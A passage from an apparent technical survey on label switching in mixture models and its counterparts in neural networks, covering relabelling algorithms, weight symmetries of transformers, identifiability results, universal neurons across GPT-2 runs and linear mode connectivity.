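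The ECR ("equivalence classes representatives") algorithm, which Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos present in *An artificial allocations based solution to the label switching problem*, compares the component each data point is assigned to in a draw with its component in a reference. If the reference assigns five data points to components 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and a draw assigns them to 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, they agree on one point. Swapping the draw's labels gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which agrees on four. This comparison takes no more computation when each component has more parameters, but it still needs a good reference.

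Relabelling also depends on the choice of distance. Zhu and Fan (2018), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, tested a method that divides each parameter's distance by that parameter's variability. Parameters that hardly vary then dominate the total. In a simulation with five components, the method misclassified one component completely.

All these methods assign a single numbering to each draw, even when two fit almost equally well. Sperrin and colleagues instead give every numbering a probability, average over the numberings, and repeat until the estimates converge. This shows where the labels are uncertain, but computing up to $k!$ probabilities for each draw is impractical for large $k$.

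### Summaries that need no labels

Some questions don't require a numbering at all. The predictive density, which gives the probability of new observations, is the same under every numbering. So is the probability that two data points belong to the same component,

$$c_{ij}=\Pr(z_i=z_j\mid\text{data}),$$

where $z_i$ is the component of point $i$. Two points near 0 share a component whether its label is 1 or 2. Egidi and colleagues note that an analyst can apply an ordinary clustering method to the table of these probabilities and obtain groups without relabelling anything.

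Statisticians can also rephrase a question so that its answer doesn't depend on the labels. With component means of 0 and 4, the difference $\mu_2-\mu_1$ is 4 in half the draws and −4 in the other half, so it averages 0, but the distance $|\mu_2-\mu_1|$ is 4 in every draw.

Jasra and colleagues consider label-free methods more satisfactory in principle because these methods add no ordering constraint. However, each new question can require its own computationally intensive search for the best answer, and some questions are about a particular component, which label-free methods don't identify. The researchers often use a label-free method for a single question, such as how to cluster the data, but prefer relabelling when they need many component-specific quantities.

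### The assignment problem

Most relabelling methods have to find the best of $k!$ numberings for each draw. Checking them all is easy for four components, but 20 components have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ numberings. Fortunately, when the total score is a sum of scores for individual pairs, this is an *assignment problem*, which has a fast solution. Given a matrix $S$ in which $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between unit $i$ in one run and unit $j$ in another, we look for the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ that maximises

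$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}S_{i\,\sigma(i)}.$$

Pairing the most similar units first can give a poor result. Take

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.8\\0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This greedy method starts with the 0.9, which leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

The *Hungarian algorithm* always finds the best pairing. It works with costs, which we can get here by subtracting every similarity from 0.9. It then subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row, and does the same for the columns:

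$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0&0.7\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so these subtractions lower every pairing's total by the same amount and don't change which is best. None of the resulting entries is negative, so a pairing made only of zeros must be optimal. Here the zeros are in the top-right and bottom-left, which is the pairing that scores 1.6.

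In larger matrices, the zeros may not yet contain a complete pairing. If they don't, the algorithm covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible and finds the smallest uncovered entry. It subtracts this number from every uncovered entry, adds it wherever two lines cross, and checks again for a complete pairing. The number of steps grows roughly as $k^3$, which is about a billion for 1,000 units.

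*Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other run, even if several units share the same match. In the example, both units in the first run are paired with the first unit in the second run, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. The average is 0.85, compared with 0.8 for the best one-to-one matching, but the second run's other unit is left unmatched. Nearest-neighbour matching never scores lower than one-to-one matching on the same similarity matrix, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

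One-to-one matching is better for testing whether two runs contain the same set of units, but it can pair units that have nothing in common. Nearest-neighbour matching is better for testing whether each unit has a close counterpart, but it can count one counterpart many times. A similar problem affects a relabelling method that Zhu and Fan describe, which groups the sampled components into $k$ clusters. If two components of one draw fall into the same cluster, the clusters don't give each component its own label, so the method discards the draw. When components are close together, it may discard a large share of the draws.

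### From components to neural units

Each remedy has a counterpart for neurons, attention heads or SAE features:

| Remedy for mixtures | Counterpart for neural units | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sort components by mean | Sort neurons by a statistic such as average activation | Neurons with similar values change places |
| Match parameters to a reference draw | Match weights to those of a reference run | Different weights can do the same job |
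| Match memberships | Match activations on the same inputs | The result depends on the inputs |
| Give numberings probabilities | Report how clearly the best match beats its rivals | Near-duplicates remain tied |
| Use label-free summaries | Compare outputs, or similarities between the network's activations on pairs of inputs | No information about single units |

With three or more runs, separate pairwise matchings can contradict one another. Unit 5 in run A may match unit 8 in run B, which matches unit 2 in run C, while matching A directly to C pairs unit 5 with unit 9. Matching every run to one reference run avoids the contradiction but makes the result depend on which run is chosen.

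The comparison with mixtures has limits. Draws from a posterior all describe the same data under the same model, whereas retrained networks may differ in more than the numbering of their neurons. Renumbering a network's neurons also requires rearranging their incoming and outgoing weights.

The closest parallel is the Bayesian neural network, which has a posterior over its weights. A network with two hidden neurons can compute $x$ as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$. The first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the neurons gives another network that computes $x$, but averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

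Researchers have tried to remove such copies with ordering constraints, such as requiring the neurons' biases (constants added to their inputs) to increase. These constraints can make individual weights easier to summarise and help approximations that would otherwise settle between copies. They can't improve predictions from the exact posterior, because all the copies make the same predictions. Sorting by bias has the same weakness as sorting by mean when several biases are close.

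### Missing, split and merged components

Relabelling assumes that every draw contains the same components in a different order. When two components are identical or both are empty, neither way of numbering them is more correct. For example, if a five-component model uses only three, swapping the two empty ones changes no data point's membership. Van Havre and colleagues note that these problems make models with deliberately too many components especially hard to relabel, and that existing tools generally don't allow for many empty components.

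When components merely overlap, which is a less extreme case, Jasra and colleagues advise care but don't consider the results meaningless. Their example uses the heights of 454 plants of two types. Stephens's algorithm separated the labels successfully, but the component means were only 13.7 and 13.9 cm, and one component had 80% of the weight, whereas the statistician C. R. Rao had estimated 57% in 1948. Jasra and colleagues conclude that the algorithm worked and showed that a single component describes the heights well enough, so correct labels did not make the components match the two types of plant.

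Uncertainty about labels can be informative. When Sperrin and colleagues fitted three or four components to the galaxy data, one numbering was nearly always clearly more plausible than the others. With five components, two numberings were often plausible, which suggests that two of the components were almost indistinguishable and might be better merged.

Relabelling can't determine how many components there should be. As Jasra and colleagues narrowed the prior on the component means for the galaxy data, the most probable number of components rose from 6 to 30, the maximum they allowed. They recommend fixing the number before relabelling.

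Fixing the number of components can discard a real one. Roodaki, Bect and Fleury (2013), in *Relabeling and Summarizing Posterior Distributions in Signal Decomposition Problems*, simulated a noisy signal made of three sine waves, one of them weak. The most probable number of waves was two, so an analyst who kept only the two-wave draws would have lost the weak one. Their method gives each component a *probability of presence* along with its usual parameters, and treats stray values as background noise. A similar measure for a neural unit or an SAE feature is the share of training runs in which it has a close match.

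Runs with the same number of components may still not match one to one. Suppose one run finds components at 0, 0.1 and 4, and another finds them at 0, 3.9 and 4. The best one-to-one matching pairs 0 with 0 and 4 with 4, which leaves 0.1 paired with 3.9. The runs may have found the same two groups, with the first run splitting the group near 0 and the second splitting the group near 4. Renumbering the components can't reveal that agreement, but merging the two close components in each run would.

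## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

Renumbering the components of a well-specified mixture is the only way to change them without changing its distribution. In a neural network, we can also rescale some neurons, mix the coordinates inside an attention head or rotate the whole residual stream, and with the right compensating changes the network still gives the same output for every input. Such a change is a *symmetry* of the network. Weight settings that differ only by symmetries belong to the same equivalence class, so a claim about the weights is invariant only if it stays true under all of these changes.

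### Renumbering, rescaling and flipping neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer that computes $f(x)=W_2\,\eta(W_1x)$. Each row of $W_1$ holds one neuron's incoming weights, the matching column of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights, and the nonlinearity $\eta$ acts on each neuron separately. To renumber the neurons, we reorder the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ in the same way. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering,

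$$(W_2P^\top)\,\eta(PW_1x)=W_2P^\top P\,\eta(W_1x)=W_2\,\eta(W_1x).$$

The first step works because $\eta$ is the same function for every neuron, so it doesn't matter whether we reorder before or after applying it. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which can be ordered in 3,072! ways, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Ordinary training is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random starting weights are equally likely in every order, and that renumbering them renumbers the trained weights in the same way. Separate runs therefore end up with different orderings.

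Networks that use the *ReLU* nonlinearity, $\max(0,z)$, have a second symmetry. For any positive $c$, $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$, so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's function. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 2), outgoing weight 3 and no bias. On the input (1, 1), its activation is 3, and it adds 9 to the output. With incoming weights (10, 20) and outgoing weight 0.3, its activation is 30, and it still adds 9.

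A second neuron has incoming weights (2, 2) and outgoing weight 1. Its incoming weights have length 2.83, against 2.24 for the first neuron, so it ranks first by length of incoming weights. After the rescaling, the first neuron's incoming weights have length 22.4, and the ranking reverses. Rankings by outgoing weight or average activation can reverse in the same way. Rescaling cannot change the direction of the incoming weights, the set of inputs that activate the neuron, or the product of the incoming and outgoing lengths (here 2.24 × 3 = 6.7).

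The tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, has a different symmetry. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, we can reverse the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output. If a tanh neuron has activation 0.9 on French text and −0.9 on English text, an equivalent network has a neuron with −0.9 on French and 0.9 on English. Sign reversals and renumbering together give $2^n\,n!$ equivalent versions of a layer with $n$ neurons, or 48 for three neurons.

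GPT-2's nonlinearity, a smooth relative of the ReLU called GELU, permits neither rescaling nor sign flips. Many newer language models use *gated* layers, in which each neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term:

$$W_d\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_gx)\odot W_ux\big),$$

where SiLU is another smooth relative of the ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. We can rescale the linear term $W_ux$ and compensate in $W_d$, but not the gate, because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, SiLU lacks the ReLU's scaling property. The factor can even be negative, so in these models the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary.

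Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, used this freedom to search for versions of trained language models that take up less space on disk. Exact symmetries reduced a compressed file of about 209 megabytes by about 14 kilobytes, with no error in the sampled outputs. Because stored weights have limited precision, rounding can slightly alter the output even when a change is algebraically exact. Koike-Akino rescaled by powers of two, which normally avoids this problem.

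### Mixing coordinates inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each token by three matrices to get a *query* $W_Qx_i$, a *key* $W_Kx_i$ and a *value* $W_Vx_i$. How strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$ depends on the score

$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j.$$

The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these form the head's *attention pattern*. The head uses these numbers to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream.

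The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. We can therefore replace $W_Q$ by $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top}W_K$ (the inverse transpose), for any invertible matrix $S$:

$$(SW_Q)^\top(S^{-\top}W_K)=W_Q^\top S^\top S^{-\top}W_K=W_Q^\top W_K.$$

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), which also score 5. $S$ can also mix coordinates. With $S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the perpendicular queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart, so the angle between two queries can change. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way, since $(W_OT^{-1})(TW_V)=W_OW_V$.

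Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the redundant parameters. A head of width $D$ has $D^2$ redundant parameters in its query-key product and another $D^2$ in its value-output product. In a standard layer with $H$ heads, these add up to $1/(2H)$ of the attention weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of width 64, so 1/24 of its attention weights are redundant, or about 1.2 million parameters. Morrow also shows that a bias added to the keys has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

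Position encodings can remove some of this freedom. GPT-2 adds position information to the token vectors before the first layer, which leaves the symmetry intact. Many newer models instead use *rotary* encodings, which group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes $(W_Qx_i)^\top R_{j-i}(W_Kx_j)$, where $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the tokens, so $S$ and its inverse cancel only if $S$ commutes with $R_{j-i}$ at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the only remaining changes rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 free parameters in the query–key product instead of 4,096. Rotary encodings do not affect the freedom in the value–output product.

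Heads can also be reordered within a layer, because the layer adds up their outputs, as long as all four matrices of each head move together. Tran and colleagues prove that rotary attention has no other symmetries, provided that its matrices have full rank and no two heads compute the same scores. They cite a similar result for attention without rotary encodings. For models in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the heads in each group must also share the same change of value coordinates.

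### Rotating the residual stream

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so changing the stream's coordinates requires changing weights throughout the network. Before a layer reads the vector $x$, a normalisation step rescales it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its *gain*. Because the gains belong to particular coordinates, we have to move them out of the normalisation step before we can rotate the stream. The next operation is always multiplication by some matrix $W$, so we can fold the gains $g$ into it by replacing $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$.

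After that we can choose any rotation $R$, replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $RW$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $WR^\top$. The stream then carries $Rx$ instead of $x$. The normalisation still divides by the same number, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. Each layer still receives the same input, because $WR^\top Rx=Wx$. Stretching one axis would not work, because it would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Tran and colleagues note that such models need a further rewriting of the weights before the symmetry holds.

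A rotation can turn the residual vector (3, 4) into (5, 0), so the value of a single coordinate means little by itself. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting lengths, cosine similarities and the angles between subspaces.

All layers share the residual stream's coordinates, so we have much less freedom to change them than the coordinates inside a layer. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, count 301 sets of coordinates in GPT-2 small that we can renumber independently: two for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the entire residual stream.

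### Privileged bases

A rotation is not a symmetry of an MLP's neurons. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive inputs (1, −1) and output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 90° to (1, 1), the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *GaugeQuant* likewise finds that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's activations, although they can absorb a rotation of an attention head's values.

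Such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its architecture makes some coordinate axes special. This is a reason to study neurons individually, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one concept. The values inside an attention head have no privileged basis. Neither do its queries and keys, unless the model uses rotary encodings, which make pairs of coordinates special but not the axes within each pair.

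The residual stream has no privileged basis in principle either, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that trained transformers have unusually extreme activations along some of the coordinate axes. They ruled out normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), whatever the coordinates. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by its recent typical size, so its first step moves every coordinate by about the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 1), the step is proportional to (−1, −1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (3.16, 0), the step is directly opposite to the gradient. Rotating the coordinates therefore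 changes Adam's path, even though it leaves the network's function unchanged.

A statement like "coordinate 300 has very large activations" can be true of a trained model and hold up every time someone analyses it, yet not be invariant. We could change the weights to rotate the large values out of that coordinate without changing any output.

### When the function determines the weights

Because of these symmetries, a network's function cannot completely determine its weights. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer, renumbering neurons and flipping signs are the only sources of this ambiguity. A network is *irreducible* if every hidden neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. Any irreducible network with the same function as an irreducible network of $n$ hidden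 neurons is one of its $2^n\,n!$ renumbered and sign-flipped versions.

The reason, as with mixtures, is linear independence. Tanh functions whose weights and biases differ by more than an overall sign are linearly independent, so if two irreducible networks compute the same function, every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Tran and colleagues' proof for attention similarly depends on the linear independence of heads.

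Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The output determines even the number of layers and neurons if the weights satisfy certain conditions. A version of the theorem in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* requires, for example, that no weight is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. Random weights satisfy the conditions with probability 1. The proof extends the network's function to complex inputs. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains that the pattern of the extended function's singularities encodes the depth, weights and biases.

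ReLU networks need a different argument. Their output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease lies where a neuron switches on or off. The creases of first-layer neurons are straight, while those of later neurons bend where they cross creases from earlier layers. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to recover a network's weights, up to renumbering and rescaling its neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) restates the conditions this requires, including that every neuron's crease must cross the creases of all neurons in the adjacent layers.

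Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, showed by construction that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output includes a network whose function determines its weights up to renumbering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. In all these architectures, such networks occupy a positive volume in the space of weights. This is weaker than the generic identifiability of mixture models, where the exceptions have volume zero.

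### Hidden symmetries

For a positive volume of weight settings, ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers also allow function-preserving weight changes beyond permuting and rescaling neurons. Grigsby and colleagues call these *hidden symmetries* and describe several ways they can arise. A second-layer neuron with only negative incoming weights and a negative bias never switches on, because its inputs are never negative, so its outgoing weights can take any value. If two neurons in successive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. In experiments with random weights, hidden symmetries became more common as networks got deeper and less common as the input dimension and layer width increased together.

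Neurons that do affect the output can have hidden symmetries as well. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe one in which some neurons reverse direction and others compensate. Suppose two second-layer neurons receive $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are never negative, and the network adds up their activations. Then

$$\max(0,h_1-h_2)+\max(0,2h_1+2h_2)=\max(0,h_2-h_1)+\max(0,3h_1+h_2).$$

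For $h=(3,1)$, the left side is 2 + 8 and the right side is 0 + 10. The first neuron on the left detects that $h_1$ exceeds $h_2$, and its replacement on the right detects the opposite. The trick still works if all the weights change slightly, so it doesn't depend on a numerical coincidence.

Removing every unnecessary neuron does not always avoid these problems. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that have continuous families of equivalents even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues build networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not, so checking a network piece by piece can miss a symmetry.

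Spare neurons allow more weight changes that leave the function unchanged. We can split a neuron with outgoing weight 3 into two copies with outgoing weights 1 and 2, or add a neuron with outgoing weight 0. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how such changes affect the similarities between a layer's activations on different inputs. These similarities are a common summary of a layer and don't depend on how its neurons are numbered. By adding, copying and rescaling neurons, they produced networks with exactly the same function whose patterns of similarity were nearly uncorrelated. They also found networks with different functions whose patterns were very similar.

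### Networks that are only nearly the same

All these uniqueness theorems assume that two networks compute exactly the same function. Networks trained from different seeds compute different functions, even if they give the same answer on nearly every test question, so the theorems don't imply that the networks' neurons correspond. Researchers study whether they do empirically, by matching neurons across separately trained networks.

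For some networks, a near match in function does constrain the weights. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that if a sequence of networks of the same size approaches the function of an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer, their weights approach that network's weights, up to symmetries. But the match may have to be extremely close, because when two neurons are almost identical, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other barely changes the output, as with two overlapping components of a mixture model.

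Two networks can agree on all the training data and still compute different functions. For example, if the first two coordinates are equal in every training input, a neuron with weights (1, 2) on those coordinates gives the same activations as one with (2, 1) or (3, 0), but the three can differ when the coordinates are unequal. Bürgin and colleagues argue that such approximate symmetries are common because real data and activations often occupy only a small part of the available space. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a limited set of inputs is enough to determine the weights, but the set has to contain whole regions of input space.

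### The case of sharp minima

*Sharpness* measures how quickly a network's loss rises when its weights move away from a minimum. Several researchers had proposed that networks in flat minima generalise better to new data, but they overlooked a symmetry. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's function.

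Consider a network with one neuron that computes $a\max(0,wx)$, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive $w$ the squared error is $(aw-1)^2$, so every pair with $aw=1$ fits the example perfectly. The largest curvature of the error there is $2(a^2+w^2)$, which is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when $w=10$ and $a=0.1$. These two networks give the same prediction for every input, so they generalise equally well.

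This argument undermined the usual measures of sharpness, but not all of them. If we change each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, the largest curvature is 4 at both points. Kwon and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to define *adaptive sharpness*, which rescaling does not affect. This made it possible to test whether flatter solutions generalise better, but in 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness often failed to predict which models generalise better.

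Another reply is that training favours some equivalent networks over others. *Weight decay*, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the version in which a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. For the neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3, both lengths would be about 2.6. If every neuron were balanced this way, ranking neurons by the length of their incoming weights would give the same order as ranking them by the invariant product of the two lengths. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights also makes the similarities between activations unique. This rule is an added assumption, like an ordering constraint in a mixture model, and a trained network may not satisfy it.

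### Which claims survive

Ablating a whole neuron has the same effect after any renumbering, rescaling or rotation, but not after the neuron is split in two, because removing one copy removes only part of the original contribution. In the mirrored example above, with $h=(3,1)$, removing the original neuron lowers the output by 2, but removing its replacement changes nothing. An ablation effect therefore depends on how a network produces its output, and it can differ between networks that compute the same function.

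In the table, we apply each symmetry only where the architecture allows it. Under renumbering, "yes" applies if we follow the neuron or head to its new number. The last column covers changes inside an MLP that preserve the MLP's output.

| Claim about | Renumber neurons or heads | Rescale or flip a neuron | Mix coordinates inside a head | Rotate the residual stream | Split or mirror a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
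| Size of a single weight | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A neuron's number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neuron's activation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angle between two residual-stream directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A head's attention pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of ablating a neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of ablating a head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
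| The network's output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

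## Neurons and attention heads across training runs

Researchers usually test whether the neurons of separately trained networks correspond by running two networks on the same inputs, pairing up their neurons and measuring how similar each pair's activations are. In language models, only a few percent of neurons have a close counterpart in other runs. Attention heads seem to correspond better across runs, but part of this difference comes from how researchers have scored them.

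### Convergent learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test photographs correctly. The researchers computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons in the same layer of two networks. The correlation is 1 when the two activations rise and fall together exactly. It doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change it.

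With nearest-neighbour matching, first-layer correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched neurons to about 0.3 for the worst. Most neurons had the same partner under one-to-one matching, but those with a different partner were often matched much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover a group of face features while the other uses five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. On average, neurons matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

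These results depended little on the measure. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave seven of the same eight best pairs in the first layer. The networks therefore shared a core of similar neurons, but each also had some of its own. Groups of neurons often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks even though the individual neurons differed, much as later researchers found for SAE features.

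### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens, took each neuron in one model and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. Each of these models has 98,304 neurons, so the best of so many correlations will be fairly high by luck alone. To allow for this, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and found the best match again. The *excess correlation* of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two:

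$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron of model $m$ and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 and whose baseline averages 0.25 has an excess of 0.55.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. To pass, a neuron has to match another neuron much better than it matches an arbitrary direction in the same layer, so two layers could hold the same information and still have no universal neurons.

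The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. Another is that the baseline, which is itself a maximum, grows with model size and leaves a smaller excess even when the real matches are equally good. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a different score, which compares whole layers of vision and language models. For one family of language models, that score rose with model size before it was corrected for the chance level of the best score over all pairs of layers, and fell with model size afterward. Neither explanation fits Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share.

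Most universal neurons have a clear interpretation. The most common kind activates on a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron activates most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to negation, or to a topic such as medicine. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a related group of next tokens, such as years. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that detect one specific thing. Many have near-duplicates in the same model, which makes one-to-one matching ambiguous.

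Few individual neurons recurred across runs, but a claim about the mix of neurons in a layer can still hold in every run. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote particular tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them just before the end.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They used the same kind of score and tried three thresholds:

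| Excess correlation above | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The share of neurons counted as universal depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the amount of training, so the figure of about 5% partly reflects the choice of 0.5 as the threshold. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

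Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small works almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons. That would be very surprising, and we would want a replication before concluding that universal neurons account for most of the MLP neurons' effect on predictions.

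### Straight lines between networks

Once the neurons of two networks are paired, we can also compare the networks by mixing their weights. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the two weight settings and $L$ the loss. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, $(1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B$ moves in a straight line from one network to the other. The *loss barrier* is the largest rise along the way:

$$\max_{\lambda}\,L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

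If the barrier is about zero, the networks have *linear mode connectivity*. Without reordering the neurons, the barrier is usually high. The two-neuron networks that compute $x$, described earlier, are an extreme case. If the two networks are identical except that one has its neurons swapped, every weight is zero at the halfway point. Undoing the swap makes the networks identical and removes the barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks found by ordinary training have linear mode connectivity after a suitable reordering.

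Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to search for the reordering:

- *Activation matching* pairs neurons that behave alike on the training data. Each layer is a separate assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm or a similar method can solve exactly.
- *Weight matching* makes the weights of the two networks as similar as possible and needs no data. It is harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, and finding the best solution is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. The algorithm therefore fixes the order of every layer but one, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this for the others until nothing changes.
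- The slowest method learns a reordering by directly reducing the loss at the halfway point. It gave the lowest barriers, though not by much.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it for ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. A barrier remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed low-loss weight settings that no reordering can connect, so connectivity depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the architecture.

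A low barrier is evidence that two weight settings lie in the same low-loss region after reordering. It does not show that the paired neurons have the same meaning, because the loss depends only on the output. Suppose a network has to add the amount of French in a text, $x_1$, to the amount of German, $x_2$, where neither amount can be negative. Network A has a French neuron, $\max(0,x_1)$, and a German neuron, $\max(0,x_2)$. Network B has two identical neurons that each compute $\max(0,\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2)$. All outgoing weights are 1, so both networks output $x_1+x_2$. A quarter of the way from A to B, the neurons have incoming weights (0.875, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.875), and the output is still $x_1+x_2$. The same is true at every other point on the straight line between them, so the barrier is exactly zero, even though B has no French neuron under any ordering.

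A high barrier isn't conclusive either. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the search may have missed a good ordering because a network has so many possible ones.

### Giving each neuron a fixed identity

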